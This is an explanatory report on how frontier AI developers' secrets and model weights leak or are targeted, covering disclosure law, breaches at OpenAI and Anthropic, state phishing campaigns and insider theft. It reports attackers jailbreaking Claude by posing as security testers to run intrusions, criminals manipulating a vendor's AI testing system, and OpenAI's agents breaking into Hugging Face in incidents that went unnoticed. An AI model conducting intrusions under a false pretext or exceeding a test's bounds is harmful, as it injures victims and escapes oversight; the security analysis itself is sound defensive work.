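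Earlier drafts of a prospectus can become public too. Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft in June. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, SEC procedure requires a company to release every such draft at least 15 days before it begins presenting to investors. Readers can then see what changed between versions. The final prospectus's cover page is also useful to a spy because it lists the outside law firms working on the sale, which hold their clients' confidential documents.

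A company's suppliers may disclose what it would prefer to keep quiet. SpaceX's prospectus records a contract to supply Anthropic with computing capacity in two data-centre clusters for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary for investors, notes that the deal became public through SpaceX's filing before Anthropic had published its own. Anthropic's larger deals with Google and Amazon appear in those companies' accounts only as part of much bigger totals. How much the public learns about a contract therefore depends partly on how large it is relative to the seller's business.

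### Planning records and satellite images

Large data centres are hard to hide. They need planning permission, a grid connection and usually permits for backup generators, and much of this paperwork is public so that residents can object to noise, fumes or water use. Epoch AI combines such records with satellite images and company announcements to track the largest AI sites.

Researchers can use satellite images of an AI data center's cooling equipment to estimate how many chips the site can run. AI chips give off so much heat that this equipment stands outside the building or on its roof, where a satellite can photograph it. Researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. That is close to the amount of electricity the site can use, from which they estimate the number of chips. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts,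 including its share of servers and cooling, a 300-megawatt site can run about 200,000. Images taken months apart show how fast construction is going.

The public can therefore learn a site's location, owner, approximate computing power and opening date, and sometimes which contractors are building it. Neither the records nor the images show which servers hold weights, how the network is arranged or who has permission to log in. States with their own satellites gain almost nothing from Epoch AI's work, and criminals without satellites would seldom have the means to attack a guarded building. Contractors' names are probably the most useful detail, because a spy could approach their staff or send someone to work for them.

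### What the law requires, and what it lets companies withhold

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model and have revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection and does not require developers to explain how they protect their algorithmic insights.

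A developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so even a vague sentence about security can have legal consequences.

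SB 53 is weaker on thefts that have already happened. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody got hurt, the developer might not have to report it. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. A June 2026 policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) would require developers to report any theft of a covered model's weights to the government, whether or not anyone is harmed.

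The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security requires them to specify which attackers their defences are meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. They give their full safety and security framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their protections or expose sensitive commercial information. Signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days.

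Neither SB 53 nor the code would necessarily make a theft public, but stock-market rules might. Rules the SEC adopted in 2023 require a listed company to announce a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and the US Attorney General can delay the announcement to protect national security or public safety. Anthropic expected its shares to begin trading on 19 November 2026, and a listed company would struggle to argue that the theft of its best model did not matter to investors.

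Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as a national version of California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, and says it would still allow redactions.

### How much should outsiders see?

Companies have an interest in describing their own security generously, and published detail helps outsiders check those descriptions. For example, a government can read Anthropic's statement about which attackers it does not claim to stop and decide whether that is acceptable. Publication also lets other companies copy good ideas, which was one of Anthropic's stated reasons for its 2025 report. The argument against publishing is that every detail saves a spy some reconnaissance.

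Security engineers have an old principle that favours openness. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. A design that fails once an opponent understands it was already weak, and publishing it lets others look for the flaw.

Some of Anthropic's controls work even when an attacker knows about them. A spy who knows that two people must approve access to the weights still has to deceive or recruit both of them. A hard limit on outgoing data also slows a thief who knows about it. With a limit of one megabit per second, copying two terabytes of weights takes about six months. But a thief who knows what transfer speed triggers an alarm can stay just below it. Decoy files and accounts, which Anthropic also uses, work only while intruders can't tell them from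 real ones.

Anyone can attack a published cipher on their own computer, and many people do, but outsiders need a company's permission to attack its network. The public can therefore judge only the description of a company's defences. Only testers with access can find out whether the defences work, and they can report to a regulator or auditor without publishing their findings.

Anthropic proposed an arrangement of this kind in June. Developers would describe their security publicly "at a general level" and give a government agency the details on request. Independent evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and publish their opinion on whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic's standard for the public version is that a reader should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who had seen everything.

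Only someone who has read both versions, such as an evaluator, can tell whether a company has met that standard. If the withheld passages describe failures in the company's monitoring, public readers would think the risk is lower than the evaluator does. The evaluator could say so without revealing the failures.

Private review also has weaknesses. A company that chooses its evaluator can choose a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and would address it partly by having government agencies rate evaluators and assign some of them at random. The full documents could also be stolen from an evaluator that holds them, so Anthropic would forbid evaluators to keep copies of confidential information and require them to protect any access they have.

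The dispute is easier to settle one kind of fact at a time, because facts differ widely in whether they help checkers or spies more. The ratings here are rough judgements.

| Kind of fact | Use to someone checking the company | Use to a spy |
|---|---|---|
| Which attackers the defences are meant to stop | High: it limits what the company can claim | Low: a determined state would try anyway |
| How many people can reach the weights | High: outsiders can compare it between companies and over time | Low without names |
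| How many serious flaws testers found, and how quickly the company fixed them | High: it shows whether the defences work | Low once the company has fixed them |
| Which named controls are in place | Moderate: it shows effort but not results | Moderate: it helps with planning |
| The speed at which an alarm sounds | High for a tester, low for the public | High |
| Who approves access to the weights | Almost none | High |

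By this reasoning, Anthropic could publish more without much danger. Its 2025 report said that outside audits had produced important suggestions for improving the design of its controls, but the company did not publish the findings. Neither that report's security chapter nor the 2026 appendix gives the number of people who can reach the weights. The company did publish names of controls, which are more useful to a spy than the findings or the number would be, and less useful to someone checking its security.

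Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't help protect staff identities. A company can replace a leaked key within minutes, but it can't replace the engineers who run its storage systems every time someone identifies them. Outsiders lose nothing when safety reports leave out these engineers' names, and Anthropic's published descriptions of its controls refer to roles rather than people. But omitting the names gives little protection by itself, because the same engineers may appear in a paper's credits or describe their work on a public profile.

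## What have breaches and accidental leaks already exposed?

Breaches and packaging mistakes have exposed things AI companies meant to keep private, including research discussions, source code, plans for unreleased products and the use of a restricted model. Neither the companies nor the journalists who covered these cases reported that anyone had accessed a frontier model's weights.

### OpenAI's research discussions and code

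In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. Executives told staff in April 2023. The public found out only in July 2024, from a New York Times report that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

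The two people said OpenAI kept quiet because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign government. OpenAI did not report the theft to the FBI, which is better equipped to find out who a hacker works for. A private individual could also sell stolen information to a state.

The newspaper did not report how long the hacker had access or which designs the staff had been discussing. OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March 2023 without the model's architecture or training method, so an outsider may have had notes on those details at about the time the company was withholding them.

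Three years later, in July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron took over several OpenAI employees' accounts for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and used them to enter an internal code repository. The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that this took less than 72 hours from their first look. The researchers proposed a harmless change to show that they had got in, then stopped. According to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after receiving the report. OpenAI later paid the team $6,500.

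Accounts differ on how valuable the repository would have been to a thief. People familiar with it told the Wall Street Journal that it held algorithmic secrets that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, but no weights, according to Zhang's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese summary of the newspaper's story. OpenAI also says the repository holds no weights. It told Reuters that the repository did not contain all its code or critical details of its models, and that it kept much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict access controls.

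Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access to the code could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). The repository could have held most of the company's code and still lacked its most valuable parts. A thief would probably have gained many engineering improvements and an unknown share of the ideas OpenAI guards most closely.

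OpenAI said its review found only limited reading of the repository, as one would expect from researchers who stopped on purpose. A thief would have kept copying, and a limit on outgoing data would slow the theft of source code less than the theft of weights, because source code is much smaller. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some intruders, but they can now use AI agents to search it.

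The effort was small by the standards of RAND's attacker grades. Three people worked for three days, or nine person-days in total, while RAND's OC2 attacker is one capable person with several weeks. The comparison somewhat overstates what amateurs could do, because the Hacktron team were professionals with access to a version of Anthropic's Claude for vetted security specialists. But Zhang cites the security company ThreatDown, which found criminals selling access to similar AI accounts for as little as $800.

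*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how the researchers got in through two flaws. One was in the software that runs OpenAI's public forum, and a fix for it had existed for about a year. The other was in OpenAI's login system. The company has not publicly described that flaw, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long the route had been open or whether anyone used it earlier.

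Other independent researchers told the New York Times they had found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and further flaws that could have exposed code and customers' chat logs. They said the company disregarded them at first, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI told Reuters that it is among the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026.

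### Anthropic's accidental releases

On 30 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally made the full source code of Claude Code, its coding tool, available for anyone to download. An update to the tool included a file that led to the code, which ran to about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic promptly withdrew the update but that developers had already copied the code more than 40,000 times.

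The code was for the harness, the software around a model that directs its use of other tools and sets limits on its behaviour. It contained no weights, which outsiders can check because the code is public. Anthropic confirmed the leak, called it a packaging error and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

Rivals gained most from the leak. The code included dozens of finished features Anthropic had not yet released, such as an assistant that keeps working when the user is away. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) points out that developers had already worked out much of how Claude Code operates, so the leak mainly revealed the company's plans.

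Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its AI coding tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, reviewed the code for the article and thought it could reveal internal processes and connections, which might help a sophisticated attacker get around the models' safeguards. That is useful reconnaissance, but an attacker would still have to break into the systems the code describes.

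Paz also thought someone had bypassed the normal release checks, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, the checks worked as designed and still let the source code through, which is arguably worse. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

Days before the March release, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible. One was a draft announcement of Mythos, described as larger and more capable than any model Anthropic then sold. In February the company had written that it had no internal model better than its best public one. A spy who relied on that statement would have learned from the draft that there was now a better model to steal, and its name.

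### Using a model without stealing it

An intruder can also gain use of a model without stealing its weights. Anthropic disclosed such a case in its August 2026 risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers rate and correct models' answers, obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable.

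Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. But the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two of those weeks. Anthropic said that nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

An adversary in the contractors' position could have used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in other people's software, or collected its answers to train another model. Two weeks of access would limit how much anyone could collect, and these users had no access to the model once Anthropic shut them out.

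The same report disclosed a much wider gap in which about 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through the vendors' platforms for eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The vendors vetted these people, but Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of them. Its review of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also admitted that its February risk report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk, so outsiders could not have spotted the problem by studying that report.

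Journalists had reported a similar incident in April. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), members of an online forum had been using Mythos Preview with the credentials of one member, who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign of activity beyond the contractor's systems. This may be the same incident as the one in the risk report, since the month, the model and the kind of supplier match. However, The Next Web's summary doesn't mention the forum or its members.

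### Why one supplier can expose many companies

The forum's members worked out where to find Mythos Preview partly from details exposed in an earlier data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train and test AI models. Mercor's customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. A contractor like this knows what each client is working on and how the contractor's workers connect to the client's systems, so one breach can expose information about several developers.

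When developers share a supplier, one breach can expose all of them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose five developers each use a different contractor, and each contractor has a 10 per cent chance of a breach in a given year. The chance that at least one developer is exposed that year is 41 per cent, but the chance that all five are is one in 100,000. If all five use the same contractor, both chances are 10 per cent. The average number of developers exposed is 0.5 a year with either arrangement, but the shared contractor is a more attractive target for spies, so its chance of a breach would probably rise above 10 per cent.

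An attack on shared software can hit companies the attackers didn't choose. In May 2026 attackers tampered with TanStack, free code packages that web developers build into their own programs. The malicious code reached two OpenAI employees' devices and searched for passwords and keys in the internal code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI said that the attackers got only limited credentials and did not compromise user data, production systems or intellectual property. Stolen credentials are useful to a spy only until the company replaces them, so how quickly OpenAI responded mattered more than how many were taken.

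Analytics services hold less sensitive material, mostly records of who uses a product and how. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, a service OpenAI used to measure traffic on its site for software developers. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations of some customers, but no conversations, passwords or API keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. A spy could have used the data to write convincing phishing messages to OpenAI's customers, but it would have helped little in reaching the company's own staff.

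Hugging Face, where many developers store and share models, is a larger point of concentration. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into it during a security test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of its production machines. Many of the models there are free to download, so an attacker would be more interested in stealing companies' private files or tampering with models that others will download.

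### How the cases compare

| Case | What was exposed | For how long | Weights reached? | What the company stated | What others confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Design details from staff discussions | Not public | No, according to two insiders | Told staff in April 2023 but not the public | Two anonymous insiders described the theft |
| Claude Code source, 2026 | About 512,000 lines of code and unreleased features | Briefly, but copies remain online | No | A packaging error; no sensitive customer data or credentials | Anyone can inspect the code |
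| OpenAI staff accounts, 2026 | An internal code repository | Open for an unknown time; the researchers took under 72 hours | No | Limited reading; flaw fixed | Hacktron described the access; insiders described the contents |
| Anthropic vendor access, 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview and other models | Several weeks; Mythos Preview for about two | No | No weights, customer data or core networks affected | April press reports, if they concern the same incident |
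| TanStack packages, 2026 | Some credentials from OpenAI's code repositories | Not public | No, by implication | No intellectual property compromised | The attack on TanStack itself was public |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Contact details of some OpenAI customers | Not public | No | No conversations, passwords or keys taken | Mixpanel confirmed a breach |

The evidence that nobody reached the weights is strongest for the Claude Code leak, because the leaked files are public. It is weakest for the vendor access and the TanStack attack, where it depends on the companies' own investigations. Those investigations may well be right, but the companies can only rule out access that their logs would have recorded.

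### Breaches that stay hidden

The table is a biased sample because it includes only incidents that were noticed and made public. In three of the six cases, outsiders knew of the problem before the company did: a developer spotted the Claude Code file, Hacktron reported its own break-in, and a tip exposed the vendor access. A spy would have kept quiet in all three. Published cases therefore over-represent accidents, friendly researchers and careless intruders relative to patient thieves.

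Companies can also take a long time to notice a breach. OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of four further incidents involving the company's AI systems, both of which OpenAI rated critical, went undiscovered or undisclosed for months. These intruders were OpenAI's own software, whose activity it could trace more easily than a foreign spy's.

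Counting cases by company would be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the vendor access, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) credits it with revealing alarming things it did not have to, assuming it has not left out the worst. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not in the table, perhaps because they had fewer breaches, or because they noticed or published fewer. The lack of published weight thefts is similarly weak evidence that none has happened, since a thief would have good reason to hide the theft and the developer might have no legal duty to announce it.

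## Which state hacking campaigns have targeted AI companies?

The clearest published case of suspected state hackers targeting a frontier AI developer is from May 2024, when they sent a handful of emails to OpenAI staff. Security companies have since published much more about spying on the technology industry, but they seldom name the victims, so outsiders can't tell how many of those victims build AI.

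### The emails to OpenAI staff

Proofpoint, a company that filters email for businesses, noticed the messages and described them the same month. The hackers wrote to fewer than ten people, all of whom seemed to have a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, according to Proofpoint's *Security Brief*. They used a free email account. Axios reported that they posed as a user who had run into problems with an AI tool at work and had put the details in an attached file. Opening the file would have displayed a list of error messages while a program called SugarGh0st installed itself in the background. SugarGh0st lets an intruder control a computer remotely, take screenshots and copy files.

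Proofpoint did not name the organisation. In October, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) described emails that a suspected China-based group had sent to some OpenAI employees in May. The attachment had the same file name as the one Proofpoint had analysed, and OpenAI's picture of the email came from Proofpoint. The two disclosures almost certainly concern the same campaign, so counting them separately would exaggerate how often state hackers are known to have targeted frontier developers.

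The pretext required almost no inside knowledge, because staff at a company with a popular product expect complaints and anyone can claim to be a user. The hackers did need names, addresses and some idea of whom to target. Proofpoint had seen only a handful of campaigns with this malware, including ones against an American telecommunications company and a South Asian government organisation. Almost all the recipients' addresses appeared to be public. But the OpenAI emails went to personal accounts as well as work ones, and personal addresses are usually harder to find.

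Proofpoint noted the hackers' interest in being connected with "technical personnel", which suggests that they had not finished their reconnaissance and did not yet know which engineers mattered. The request may also have been meant to make them look like real customers, who might ask the same thing when reporting a fault.

OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source whose security team had seen the emails. It then contacted the employees and found that its existing controls had kept the messages out of their work inboxes. OpenAI called the attempts unsuccessful but did not say what happened to the messages sent to personal accounts, which company filters don't cover.

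The campaign used a free email account, a variant of an old hacking program and fewer than ten messages, all within the means of an OC2 attacker, RAND's second-lowest grade. Proofpoint considered the malware unsophisticated but the choice of targets extremely precise. A state with far greater resources may still start with cheap tools because it loses little if they fail, so the emails don't show what the same state could do if OpenAI were a top priority.

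OpenAI also found and banned ChatGPT accounts that used the same servers as the campaign. The users had asked about known software flaws, subjects that would interest government employees, and attachment names that filters would not block. They had also asked for variations on a job recruitment message. OpenAI concluded that the answers gave them nothing they could not have found in public sources.

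### Posing as an AI company's employee

Hackers can also use an AI developer's name to deceive other people. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an AI policy analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude. Starting in July, the group impersonated a former White House technology official and a former State Department economist. It invited experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls. Later messages carried malware or led to pages that steal passwords.

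Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls the group TA419 and describes it as aligned with China. The group had targeted think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least 2025. Fewer than ten people received the AI-themed emails, and Proofpoint concluded that the group wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy rather than to steal technology.

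The group was therefore not attacking an AI company, but a successful theft could have helped someone who was. Policy experts correspond with people at AI developers, and a stolen mailbox would show who those people are, how they write and what they are discussing. A fake message that continued one of those conversations would be far harder to spot than a stranger's complaint about ChatGPT.

### What CrowdStrike's 58 per cent measures

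The most widely quoted figure on state hacking of technology companies comes from the American security company CrowdStrike (2026). It attributed more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions on the sector between April 2025 and March 2026 to hackers linked to China. CrowdStrike said in the title of its press release on the finding that China steals AI capabilities it can't build.

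The figure covers much more than AI. According to TechInformed, CrowdStrike's technology sector includes computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software. CrowdStrike's public summary does not name any AI developer as a victim. Some of the hackers it describes had other aims, such as reading government communications in East and Southeast Asia through technology companies' mail systems, or reaching the companies' customers.

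CrowdStrike's blog post is more cautious than the press release. In it, CrowdStrike infers from China's industrial strategy that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target". The Washington Times (2026) nevertheless reported that Chinese hackers were increasing attacks aimed at stealing American AI. Showing an increase would require figures for an earlier year, and the 58 per cent is a share, which can rise while the number of attacks falls.

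It is also unclear what the 58 per cent is a share of. CrowdStrike attributes 47 per cent of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against the sector to a single North Korean group. In these operations a person works inside the victim's systems instead of relying on malware. CrowdStrike has elsewhere described the 58 per cent as a share of "interactive intrusions", which normally means the same thing. The two figures add up to 105 per cent, so they can't be shares of the same set of attacks. The 58 per cent may exclude the North Korean group's schemes to get hired under false identities, which are mainly meant to make money, but the public summaries contain no explanation.

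CrowdStrike attributes 65 per cent of hands-on-keyboard operations against technology companies to criminals, which leaves at most 35 per cent for states. If the North Korean group carried out 47 per cent of the state operations, all other state hackers, including China's, carried out at most 19 per cent of the total.

CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it counts, so it has a reason to stress the danger, though it also sees many intrusions directly. The finding may help a technology company decide which state's hackers to study first, but it doesn't measure how often anyone attacks AI developers. It also excludes copying done without a break-in, such as distillation. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* notes that in April 2026 the White House accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

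### What attackers now leave to AI

SweetSpecter used ChatGPT to answer questions in 2024 but did the hacking itself. By September 2025, another group was using an AI agent to do most of its hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded but did not name the victims, so it is unclear whether they included an AI developer.

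The hackers chose the targets. Claude then catalogued each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported its findings, working on several targets at once. A person decided whether to break in, and later which data to take. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as security firm employees testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes on the task. At ten minutes of review for every four hours of machine work, one person could in principle supervise 24 targets. If people did 10 to 20 per cent of the work throughout, as Anthropic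 estimated, the number would be roughly five to ten.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so they had to check its results. The long run of activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and the company banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

This reconnaissance was mostly of computer systems, but a case that OpenAI published in October 2025 suggests that AI can also do reconnaissance on people. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group with signs of working for Chinese intelligence that looked into using a DeepSeek model to read web pages, compile a list of email targets and generate material likely to interest each person on it. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group ever built such a system.

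Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to gather information from public sources and build target lists for phishing. The group's AI agents also checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and operations, mainly government, military and diplomatic bodies and drone makers.

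A Chinese-speaking group described in the same report ran 13 AI agents on a schedule to collect material from chosen websites, including public American military pages, contract notices and social media profiles. Another program summarised and scored the material and delivered the results as intelligence digests. A separate system searched for computers exposed to the internet and used the results of each round to choose what to scan next. Much of this continued while the operators were away. The group targeted about fifty organisations.

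The attackers in the report who directly targeted AI companies were criminals. A Russian-speaking group tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its passwords and keys, including keys to several developers' models. It then used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in about four days. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic says every attempt failed. Unlike these criminals, the contractors who reached Mythos Preview already had legitimate work at Anthropic's vendors.

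Other criminals in the report went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A security team that reviews its alerts every morning would discover the intrusion after the attackers had taken control.

AI also makes junior staff worth researching. When a person had to read each profile, a spy would study a few promising employees and ignore the rest. An AI agent can study everyone at the company for little extra cost. But the emails still have to reach people, and recipients can still report suspicious messages.

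Nobody outside the AI companies knows how common these methods are. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects. The company reported cases it chose as the most notable, and it sees only what people do with Claude.

### How investigators decide who was responsible

Investigators attribute an attack by comparing the malware, the servers, the language of the hackers' files and the victims with those of earlier attacks. Proofpoint linked TA419 to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), a news report. Mistakes by the hackers can provide better evidence. OpenAI connected one of the ChatGPT accounts in its October 2025 case to a known group because someone had reportedly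 sent phishing messages from the account's email address.

SugarGh0st is a version of Gh0st RAT, an older program that many Chinese-speaking hackers have used, so finding it does not identify a particular group. Cisco Talos, the research team that first reported SugarGh0st, saw the 2024 AI emails as a sign that hackers were using it against a wider range of targets. One file in those emails was nearly identical to a file Cisco Talos had already published, which the same hackers may have reused or someone else may have copied. Proofpoint confirmed only that traces in earlier campaigns suggested Chinese-speaking operators, and said it had no further evidence to strengthen the attribution.

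Clues that share a source are weaker evidence than independent clues. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that a certain group is responsible and finds three clues, each four times as likely if that group did it as if someone else did. If the clues are independent, the odds rise to 64 to 1. If an imitator could have copied all three from one published report, the odds are closer to 4 to 1. OpenAI's attribution of the 2024 emails has a similar weakness because it relies on an unnamed "credible source". That source may have been Proofpoint, so the two companies' conclusions may not be independent.

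If investigators attribute an attack to China partly because the victims work on AI, they can't then cite the attack as independent evidence that China spies on people who work on AI.

Even a correct identification of the hackers may not show who gave the orders. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales*, a study of phishing by a group that impersonated known people, suggests that the group may have been civilian contractors paid to break into email accounts while others carried out the surveillance. In its 2026 report, Anthropic identified two members of the Chinese-speaking group as computing undergraduates in Hunan province, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. This identification is unusually precise, but it does not establish that a government employed them.

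AI is making some of these clues less useful. Clumsy English used to give foreign hackers away, but OpenAI found that better language was one of the main benefits ChatGPT gave the group in its October 2025 case. Some errors remained, such as implausible contact details in the signatures. Anthropic no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign that a state is behind an attack, because individuals can now run operations that once needed a skilled team.

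Attributions also differ in what they claim. "Chinese-speaking" describes the hackers' language, "China-aligned" describes whose interests they seem to serve, and "state-sponsored" means that a government backs them. Headlines often reduce all three to "Chinese hackers". Anthropic used "state-sponsored", the strongest of the three terms, for the group behind the 2025 campaign, and said it had "high confidence" in that attribution, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). It did not publish its evidence for the link to the Chinese state, so outsiders can't check the claim.

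China's government has repeatedly denied that organisations in the country carry out such attacks and has accused others of smear campaigns (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). Its embassy in Washington did not immediately answer a request for comment on TA419. A government would probably deny espionage whether or not it was responsible, so the denials are poor evidence either way. Several separate investigations have pointed to China, and although any one of them could be wrong, it is unlikely that they all are.

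### How much did the hackers rely on public information?

None of the published descriptions of these emails mentions an unannounced project, an internal tool or anything else that only an insider would know. Nobody has shown where the hackers looked, so the table compares what each group needed to know with where it could have found that information.

| Campaign | What the hackers needed to know | Was it public? |
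|---|---|---|
| Emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | Who worked there, their work and personal addresses | Names and many work addresses, probably; personal addresses, less often |
| False AI policy experts, 2026 | Real experts' names, careers and current interests | Almost certainly all of it |
| Claude Code intrusions, 2025 | Which organisations to attack and where their systems were weak | The organisations, yes; the weaknesses only through probing |
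| Russian espionage, 2026 | Who worked on Ukraine and drones, and how to reach them | In part; the group also used stolen records |

Public information was probably enough for the hackers in both email campaigns to choose recipients and write to them. It mattered much less in the Claude Code intrusions, where the hackers learned about each target by examining its systems. Cases like these may exaggerate how much hackers rely on public sources, because a message based on inside knowledge would fool more people and be discovered less often.

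The Russian group went beyond public information by breaking into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, then combining stolen guest records with data from guests' own devices to choose further targets. An engineer with no public profile would still appear in a hotel's records after travelling to a conference.

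## What part have employees and false job applicants played?

Employees already have an account, a badge and a reason to be in the building, so they can steal information without phishing anyone. A software engineer at Google carried out the best-documented theft of AI secrets from a frontier developer. States have also recruited technology workers and placed their own people in remote jobs, but as far as the public evidence shows, they have seldom done so to target AI.

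### The Google engineer

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. He copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, according to the Justice Department's March 2024 press release, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. The files covered the hardware in Google's AI data centres and the software that runs it, including the system that assigns work to the chips.

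The charges concerned files that count as algorithmic insights, not model weights. A company planning its own computing cluster could have used them to save years of trial and error. A document about the start-up Ding later founded mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Prosecutors alleged that Ding pasted text from Google's source files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google's software for detecting outgoing confidential data missed them. A limit on outgoing traffic would not have helped either. If the files averaged one megabyte each, a one-megabit-per-second connection would have carried all 500 files in a little over an hour.

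About three weeks after the first upload, a young Chinese technology company offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. He spent the following winter in China, where he met investors for the company, and by May 2023 he had founded his own. Google did not know about his involvement with either company. In December 2023, prosecutors say, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance so that he seemed to be at work in the United States while he was in China.

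According to the indictment, Google noticed that month that Ding had uploaded files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave Google, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Within a week he had booked a one-way flight to Beijing. At the end of December, 19 months after the first upload, Google learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing, and only then found the earlier uploads.

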